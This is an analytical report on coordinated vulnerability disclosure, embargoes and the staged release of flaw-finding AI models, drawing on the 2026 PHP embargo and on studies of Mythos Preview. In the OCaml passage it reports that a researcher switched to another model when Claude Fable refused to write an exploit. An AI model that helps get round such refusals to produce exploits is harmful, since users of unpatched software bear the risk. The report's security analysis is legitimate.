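Some flaws need repairs from many companies at once. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in most modern processors, two forms of which they named Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain, and a malicious program can use them to work out passwords or other data in memory it isn't allowed to read.

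Project Zero reported the Spectre processor flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Operating systems, browsers and cloud services also needed changes, so Project Zero set aside its 90-day disclosure deadline and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The flaws became public on 3 January, 216 days after the report. Linux developers had been making unusual changes in public, outsiders guessed the reason, and the press reported it. The largest companies had fixes ready or nearly ready. Some smaller cloud companies and operating-system projects had not been told and had to start work on fixes after the news broke.

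Even seven months wasn't long enough to get every fix right. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

Several teams had found the flaws independently, and all of them reported what they found. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the company Cyberus Technology also discovered Meltdown, and a group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher also discovered Spectre. The weakness had been in processors for about two decades, but recent research had drawn attention to that part of processor design, which probably explains why the teams all looked there at about the same time.

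### How rare is rediscovery?

Each day of an embargo gives attackers another chance to find the flaw before users get the fix, so embargoes make sense only if rediscovery is rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people find about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year. RAND, an American research institute, made the estimate in a 2017 study of roughly 200 exploits from a private collection.

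If the risk is the same every day, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during an embargo is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(mt)

t is the length of the embargo in years, and m is the rate of rediscovery as a multiple of RAND's estimate. For a 90-day embargo (t of about 0.25) with m at 1, P is about 1.4 percent, so a researcher in 2017 could wait three months at little risk. The larger values of m in this table are illustrative, not measured.

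| Length of embargo | RAND's rate | Ten times that rate | Fifty times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13% | 52% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 18% | 62% |

RAND's rate may have been too low even in 2017. The owners of a private collection prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND could also count only public rediscoveries, so it would have missed an attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws in browsers and other widely used software and put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year. For Android, they found a rate of about 20 percent within 90 days. Rediscoveries therefore seem to cluster, perhaps because people adopt the same new tool or read the same paper. A formula that assumes a constant daily risk will then understate the danger in the first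 weeks.

However, P is the chance that anyone finds the flaw, whether or not they are an attacker. If the second finder also reports it, users aren't harmed. The risk of an embargo depends on the share of finders who are attackers, which is unknown.

If rediscovery has become much more common, the case for shorter embargoes is stronger. At fifty times RAND's rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 14 would lower the risk of rediscovery during the embargo from 52 percent to 11 percent. But the AI tools that make rediscovery more likely also generate more reports, so maintainers need more time for each one. Anthropic's shorter deadlines reduce the risk of rediscovery but are harder for overloaded maintainers to meet.

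### The PHP embargo of 2026

In 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, kept two critical flaws secret for ten weeks. There had also been an earlier delay involving the more serious one. With that flaw, if a request reached its memory limit at a particular point while PHP was writing data, PHP could leave the data half-written and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run programs on a web server without logging in.

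A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the language's developers. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure". The delay supports the case for deadlines, since no outside finder had set one. But the team also had no proof at the time that anyone could exploit the flaw, and it might have acted faster with such proof.

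Calif, a security firm, reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz found the flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. OpenAI sent further ways of attacking it on 18 September. The first reports from the three parties came within 13 days. At RAND's rate, the chance of even one rediscovery in that time would be about 0.2 percent.

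The three were not entirely separate. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The case is also a poor basis for estimating how often rediscovery happens in general, because PHP is an unusually attractive target and the case is famous partly because of the coincidence. Still, it suggests that rediscovery is more than a remote risk when several well-equipped teams are searching important code.

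The developers released their fix 71 days after the first report, within the customary 90 days but well outside the 30 that Anthropic now allows for critical flaws. Under a 30-day deadline with no exception, the details would have come out on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix. According to Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged Wiz's report only after 28 days, although the foundation says fixing the flaw had been its top priority since 11 August.

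Much of the time went into coordination. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the packages that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team worked with Linux distributors, makers of ready-to-run server images and large cloud hosts. The team also helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare wrote rules to block attacks on sites that hadn't yet installed the fix. These preparations were a benefit of secrecy, but they required telling close to 100 vendors.

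The embargo broke down in its last days. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that sells secured builds of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using a frontier AI model and a "basic prompt", according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online, without technical details, and the PHP project brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the copies sped up the development of exploits.

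At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard released patched builds, more than six hours before everyone else. Barnes (2026) reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that Lorenc defended the early release by saying that the flaw was easy to find, that much was already public, and that other vendors had confirmed exploits in real attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that embargoes could never last if probing were enough to end them, because "someone is always probing".

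Lorenc had a point that secrecy was worth little once a hint and a simple prompt could reveal the flaw. But for those six hours, Chainguard's users had a fix that most other people did not, and AI makes such a gap more dangerous because attackers can quickly work back from the fix to the flaw.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw during the embargo. Amazon saw the first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives the same date and says mass activity followed shortly after the release. The first attackers might have heard a rumour, as Chainguard had, or found the flaw on their own. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none of the millions of attempts had yet succeeded,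 according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

The security company Qualys counted 167 million PHP installations on its customers' systems. Twelve hours after publication, about one in a thousand had the update (Ward, 2026, *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*). The embargo ensured that most operators could get a fix as soon as they heard of the flaw, but it couldn't make them install it. For nearly all of them, the most dangerous period began when the embargo ended.

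### Should flaws found with AI be secret at all?

Some maintainers had begun to doubt embargoes months before the PHP release. Jeremy Stanley helps handle vulnerability reports for the OpenStack cloud software. In April, he wrote on a public mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) that he was "sorely tempted" to assume others could easily discover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also thought nobody should use a language model to write patches or descriptions for a flaw under embargo.

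In the oss-sec mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree. He pointed to the Linux kernel's guidance on security bugs and to a talk about three programs that look up internet addresses. The kernel team's position is understandable because it receives many duplicate reports on the same day. By the time those arrive, knowledge of the bug is already spreading, and a closed list mainly stops other developers from seeing that someone has fixed it.

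How a flaw was found roughly indicates whether attackers will find it too. Another contributor to the oss-sec mailing list distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer and one that takes Anthropic an expensive search. Far more people could repeat the first search tomorrow than could afford the second. A project could therefore ask finders which model they used and how much the search cost. Duplicate reports are also useful evidence, and someone in the same thread suggested using them to decide what to fix first.

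Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Within about ten minutes of him and his colleagues sharing a patch for discussion, his website received suspicious requests that disguised parts of the file path to try to reach files outside the website's folder. Automated scanners send such requests to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His own test is stronger evidence that attackers can find an exploit before a patch is public. Knowing only roughly what a flaw was about, he used his AI agents to find an exploit, switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have done so "well before the public patch was available".

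Open-source developers usually discuss changes in public, so they can hardly avoid giving hints about flaws. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, an embargo protects users only until outsiders suspect that one exists. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need to patch and release faster. Chainguard's discovery supports him, since the company started from little more than the name PHP. Project Zero's weekly announcements also name products, but an entry such as "Image Frameworks" at Apple covers a lot of code that researchers already search. Such an entry therefore probably helps attackers less than a rumour about a specific patch.

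Stenberg decided to handle curl's minor flaws in the open, which reserves embargoes for the flaws where secrecy is most valuable. In the public tracker, any volunteer can help with a report and duplicates are easy to spot. However, a finder could underrate a serious flaw and publish it before the maintainers have looked at it. That risk seems tolerable for curl, where few flaws turn out to be serious, but a project with more dangerous code or less experienced finders might decide differently.

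### What doesn't carry over to models

In one respect, a lab can hold back a model more easily than people can keep a flaw secret. Close to 100 vendors had to know about the PHP flaw. Any of them could end the embargo by revealing it, and nobody could take the knowledge back from them. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and withdraw their access, but it loses that control once anyone can download the model.

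Delaying a model's release differs from embargoing a flaw in how the delay ends. An embargoed flaw has an owner, a fix and an end date. PHP's developers, for example, knew which code to repair and could publish once they had repaired it. But even if maintainers fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview had found by May, the model could still find more in projects that nobody had scanned and in code that programmers wrote in June. No single repair makes the model safe to release, so a lab has to choose some other condition for ending the delay.

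Under an embargo, maintainers also know what to fix. wolfSSL's developers spent their thirteen days of secrecy repairing a flaw they knew about. If a lab withholds a model and hasn't scanned a project, that project's maintainers might use the delay to hire help or speed up their releases, but they can't fix flaws they haven't heard of. How much the delay helps them therefore depends on whether the lab shares findings, or gives defenders access through a staged release, in the meantime.

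A fixed release date for a model would also fail to put pressure on the right people. When Project Zero publishes an unpatched flaw, the vendor that missed the deadline takes most of the blame. The model's release would expose the users of every slow project at once. Maintainers who had worked hard without access to the model would suffer along with those who had ignored their reports. An announced date might still persuade large companies to prepare.

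Rediscovery is also a bigger problem for a capability than for a single flaw. An attacker who rediscovers a flaw endangers the users of one product, but if another developer builds a model of similar ability and releases it freely, attackers can search any software they like, and the first lab's restraint no longer protects anyone from that ability. In September 2026, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on 100 exploit-writing tasks. It took full control of the target program's execution in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to the results Willison quotes. RAND's figures measure how often people find the same flaw, not how quickly competitors build the same kind of model, so a lab can't use them to calculate how long its lead will last.

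## What was measured after AI began finding flaws in bulk

If AI had overwhelmed the people who repair software, fixes should be taking longer, more reported flaws should be staying open, or attackers should be exploiting more of them. Two studies from November 2026 looked for these signs. Lbath and colleagues compared public records from 2026 with those from the previous decade. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not. Their results suggest that large vendors have kept up with the flaws that become public, but that maintainers have not fixed most of the flaws reported to them in bulk.

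### The rise in public records

From January to October 2026, vendors and other issuers published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues found increases in every class of vulnerability, although two thirds of the growth came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft. The share of flaws rated high or critical rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent from July to October 2026, and it also rose within the same set of issuers.

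Nobody knows how much of this increase is due to AI. In 2025, 268 records credited an AI system with the discovery. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, which is still under 3 percent of the total. The true share must be higher, since most records don't mention any tool. The records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to people or teams that had never had one before. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. This change also points to AI, because capable tools that anyone can use would explain why so many newcomers appeared at once.

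The number of records grew most among vendors and projects reporting on their own code, which issued 2.8 times as many as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Third parties issued 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Vendors usually publish a record together with the fix, so many of the additional records also mean additional repairs. Vendors' repair capacity must therefore have grown a good deal in 2026.

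### Firms with Mythos Preview and firms without it

Mosk studied 13 firms with early access through Project Glasswing: the twelve launch partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. The data run from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk measured how much disclosures changed in each group and took the difference, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. In simplified form, the equation is:

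log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has joined and 0 otherwise. Using the logarithm compares the groups' proportional growth, which is fairer when one group discloses far more than the other, and adding 1 allows for months with no disclosures. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms'. The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month.

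High-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The result did not depend on any one firm, and the effect disappeared when Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier.

The Chinese firms are not an ideal comparison group, however, because they are mostly much smaller and disclose flaws under the state's two-day reporting rule. When the comparison group included only the 27 best-known Chinese firms, the rise was about 90 percent. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened disclosure after the launch, and public records of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month.

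The Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for this, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 0.486, or about 63 percent. That may be too low, because the calculation attributes March's increase to Opus, although many partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

The rise was only about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, and this estimate was much less certain. Part of the difference may come from timing, because Mosk had to end this comparison in May, before Anthropic gave access to about 150 more unnamed organisations on 2 June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Anthropic had given access to more than 40 other unnamed organisations at the launch. If some of the 26 firms were among them, the comparison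 understates the effect of access.

Individual firms varied widely, as these monthly averages from Mosk show:

| Firm | Launch partner? | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Linux Foundation | Yes | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | No | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Fortinet | No | 16 | 20 | 8 |
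| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| TP-Link | Barred | 7 | 10 | 18 |

Oracle's disclosures rose more steeply than those of any launch partner in the table, but Oracle may have gained access in June. Among the firms that certainly had no access, some disclosed more flaws than before and others disclosed fewer.

The study's most serious gap is that it covers only disclosed flaws. The estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within about a month. At 470 a month, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because some of the flaws are in other partners' software and many may never need a CVE record. But a firm could know of thousands of unfixed flaws it hasn't disclosed without affecting Mosk's results, and Mosk acknowledges that fixing capacity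 may already be the limit for undisclosed flaws.

### Outside researchers and newcomers

Large vendors pay outsiders who report flaws in their products, and these outsiders did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers without that background, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely to stay active as before. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model hadn't reached.

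This shift improves the security of the other vendors' products but also gives those vendors more reports to handle. The extra work seems small. The 981 researchers who had mostly studied Glasswing firms' code used to report, together, about 20 flaws a month in other non-Chinese code. Multiplying that by two and a half would give 50 a month, spread over thousands of vendors. The evidence for the shift is imperfect because these researchers' reports to Glasswing firms had been gradually declining before the launch.

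Newcomers made a much bigger difference. Flaws that outsiders found in the average Glasswing firm's products rose from 18 to 54 a month, mostly because of people who had received no credit for finding flaws in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other organisations with access, but many were individuals who presumably used public AI models. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public therefore did not prevent a surge of outside reports, even to the largest vendors.

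### Whether attackers have become faster

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. Mosk found that this share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, however. If attackers exploit 6 flaws, the share is 1.7 percent when there are 350 flaws and 0.6 percent when there are 1,000, but the damage is the same. Flaws found by scanning are also less likely to be under attack than those found by investigating break-ins, so more scanning lowers the share almost automatically.

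The data on attacks are thin too. In the study period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms but not a smaller rise. So the data show no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, but they don't prove that Mythos Preview prevented any attacks.

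*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), likewise found that attackers had exploited flaws discovered with AI at about the same rate as all flaws published in the first half of 2026. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent.

Security companies disagree about whether attacks now come sooner. Lbath and colleagues say they don't, based on flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of the CVE record. The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. But *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of the security company Mandiant's annual report, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024,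 according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch to the first known attack, while Lbath and colleagues count from the CVE record to CISA's listing. CISA can hardly list a flaw long before it has a record, so if attackers secretly use a flaw for two months before the patch, Lbath and colleagues would record a delay of about zero and Mandiant would record minus 60 days.

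A mean is also much more sensitive than a median to a few extreme cases. Suppose attackers start using one flaw 45 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 3 and 4 days after theirs. The median is two days after the patch, but the one early attack pulls the mean to seven days before it.

The mean time-to-exploit also falls when zero-days make up more of the sample. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the mean's drop from 32 days to 5 by 2023 partly to the growing share of zero-days and partly to faster attacks on patched flaws. Operators can respond to faster attacks on patched flaws by installing updates sooner, but against zero-days they need someone to find the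 flaw before attackers do.

Mandiant's figure describes 2025, so it can't show the effect of Mythos Preview or later models. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and most of the fall had happened by 2023.

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are mixed. Of the flaws newly added to its list of exploited flaws, 23.4 percent had been exploited on or before the day they were published, down from 28.9 percent in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the share at 23.6 percent for 2024, so 2025 may have been the unusual year. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, but the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

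About 30 percent of the 495 cases in that median are flaws that had been public for more than a year before anyone noticed an attack, according to the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The median can therefore fall because fewer old flaws come under attack, even if nothing changes in the first month, when operators are rushing to install the patch. This may also be why vendors describe the same period so differently. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report Shows Exploited High and Critical-Severity Vulnerabilities Surged* (2026) said that the time between disclosure and confirmed exploitation was still collapsing.

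All these series include only attacks that someone noticed. Google Cloud acknowledges that first exploitation dates often stay private and that some attacks probably go undetected for a while. Lbath and colleagues therefore leave open whether defenders have kept up with the extra findings or attackers are not yet using AI at scale or in ways the lists capture. If the second explanation is correct, the flat series could change quickly.

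### Why the time to fix looks stable

Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers became slightly faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They needed 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system.

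Mosk used the same programme's reports to check whether the Glasswing vendors had slowed down relative to other vendors outside China. The best estimate was that they had sped up, and, allowing for statistical uncertainty, Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent, or roughly two weeks on a typical wait of 110 days. Linux distributors, whose security teams did not have the model, still took a median of one day after publication to ship fixes for flaws in the Glasswing vendors' software.

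These results are reassuring about large vendors, but they are less independent of each other than they look, since both studies rely on the Zero Day Initiative. The initiative checks and pays for the flaws it passes on, and none of the advisories that Lbath and colleagues sampled credits an AI system. Their median therefore suggests that the surge didn't delay ordinary, well-prepared reports, but it can't show how long a maintainer takes to handle the 300th report from an AI model.

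The median also covers only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it can hide a growing backlog. Suppose a vendor receives ten reports a month and fixes each one in 100 days. Reports then rise to 40 a month, and each month the vendor fixes the ten most serious in 100 days and never gets to the rest. The median is still 100 days because the other 30 reports have no fix date, but the backlog grows by 30 a month.

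Even if a vendor fixes every reported flaw, its backlog can grow while its repair time stays the same. If 10 reports arrive each day and each takes 100 days to fix, 1,000 are open at any time. If 20 arrive each day and the repair time is unchanged, 2,000 are open, and attackers have twice as many unfixed flaws to find.

The Zero Day Initiative's median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, the highest in the series and well past its 120-day deadline. This may be a sign of strain, but the quarter covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the rise could easily be chance.

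### Which reports maintainers fix

The share of all reports that lead to a fix is more informative, because it counts the neglected ones. Lbath and colleagues collected these shares for nine sets of reports:

| Source of reports | Type | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
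| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated Google services that look for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source projects that have signed up, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, while FuzzingBrain and XBOW are AI systems from other developers. The security firm Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet.

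Maintainers fixed 58 to 94 percent of the curated reports but 5 to 26 percent of the bulk reports. AI did not create this gap. Maintainers fixed about the same share of syzbot's reports as of Anthropic's reviewed ones, and the syzbot figures are from 2019 to 2023, before AI models were finding flaws in large numbers.

Patch the Planet's bulk reports led to 506 fixes, more than the 469 from all three curated programmes together, so fewer reports don't necessarily lead to more repairs. But Patch the Planet also left 1,612 reports open, compared with 56 for the curated programmes. Someone who wants as many repairs as possible might still prefer the bulk programme, but those worried about leaks or rediscovery would object to leaving so many flaws unfixed when outsiders know about them.

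Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the differences solely to how reports were sent, because the programmes also differ in other ways. The people who run a curated programme can choose serious flaws and follow up each one. Many of Project Zero's reports went to large vendors with paid security teams. Some bulk reports are wrong. Of the 886 XBOW reports that companies had closed, they had judged 72 percent genuine. Several of the newer programmes also include reports too recent for anyone to have fixed.

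OSS-Fuzz is the most useful exception. It sent far more reports than any other programme in the table, and projects still fixed 71 percent within 90 days. The projects had chosen to take part and had made the testing a regular part of their work. Some projects can evidently manage a large number of reports if they have agreed to receive them and have a routine for handling them.

### Firefox and other owners who search their own code

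Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its own browser, Firefox. Lbath and colleagues identify Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft as three vendors that shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. By comparison, the 680 projects on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had patched 629 findings by November, an average of less than one each.

Developers who search their own code can avoid some of the work that slows down outside reports. Security firms had reviewed just over a third of the reports Anthropic had sent to outside projects by November, but maintainers have to triage even reviewed findings again. The other reports went straight to the maintainers, who had to do all the triage. Mozilla's engineers know their code, so they can judge a finding themselves, fix related bugs together and schedule the release. They also decide when to run the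 next search, and can wait until they have dealt with the last batch.

Mosk found a similar pattern at the Glasswing firms. Before gaining access, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found; afterward, it published 32. Vendors usually publish a flaw with its fix, so these firms evidently fixed more flaws as well as finding more.

Ownership probably isn't the whole explanation. Mozilla and the other large vendors have paid security engineers and extensive automated tests, which a volunteer project may lack. Some smaller projects, such as curl and radare2, have quickly handled batches of outside reports they had asked for, but their lead maintainers had paid time to make the repairs. The figures for large vendors therefore can't show how many flaws a volunteer with a few free evenings would fix if a lab offered the same model and no help.

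## What AI labs have made release depend on

In a staged release, a lab gives a model to successively wider groups and has to decide what must happen before the next group gets it. The lab could wait for evidence about misuse, for better safeguards, for a government's agreement, or for defenders to finish their repairs. Labs have used the first three conditions. The fourth, waiting for repairs, is what this report means by pacing.

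### Staged release before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI wrote that the stages would give people time to assess the models' properties, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the impact of each release.

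The staged release therefore gave OpenAI more information than protection. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had published samples of the model's output so that researchers could build detectors, and its own detector recognised text from the full model about 95 percent of the time. But it had never made the release depend on reaching a particular detection rate. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so for roughly the last two months that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download a similar one.

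Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described six levels of access to a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can control risks better near the closed end, but fewer outsiders can study the model and more power stays with the company. A lab can use the gradient to see what it gives up at each level, but the paper gives no rule for when to move from one level to the next.

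Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* proposed more specifically that developers keep the model on their own computers and let people use it remotely. This would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while leaving safe uses available. For this to work, a developer has to restrict what users can do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Structured access has no built-in end date, so a lab could keep the restrictions for as long as it runs the model.

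In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommended that society also adapt alongside such controls, by reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. A hospital's defences would include installing patches, and its remedies would include restoring records from backups after an attack.

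Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, put the same idea in terms of time in an April 2025 essay. Toner argued that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong approach, because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. But a capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available only later. Toner called the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and urged governments and companies to use it to strengthen their defences. A single lab can waste this buffer but can't extend it very far, because its length depends largely on how quickly the cost of AI falls.

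In *Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the proposal closest to what labs did in 2026. They called it "differential access", which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities to favour defenders. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the riskiest by default. Ee and colleagues argued that even in the strictest case, defenders should get access early so that they can prepare for attackers who obtain something similar. These writers all want defenders to use the wait well, but none of them says how many repairs would be enough to end it.

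### Project Glasswing

Anthropic followed roughly this plan with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to its launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said it wanted to put the model's abilities to use in defence before similar ones spread to developers who might be less careful. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Recipients could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but only the donations could pay a maintainer's wages.

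The announcement also included a condition for wider release. Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted users eventually to have models of that class. It first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it intended to try on a less dangerous model before using them on models of that class. Although the programme was meant to help defenders prepare, the condition for wider release depended on Anthropic's own technology, and engineers might finish the safeguards long before anyone finished the repairs.

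Anthropic repeated the condition on 22 May. It said it had not released such models because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent them from causing severe harm. It hoped for a general release once it had "the far stronger safeguards we need".

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they were chosen because of the damage a breach could do, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The announcement did not require partners to show that they could fix what they found, though a company that scans its own code has good reason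 to consider that first.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, which is an estimate of Toner's buffer. It planned to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but said it had not yet developed the safeguards for a general release.

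### One model, two versions

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to the launch post, the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

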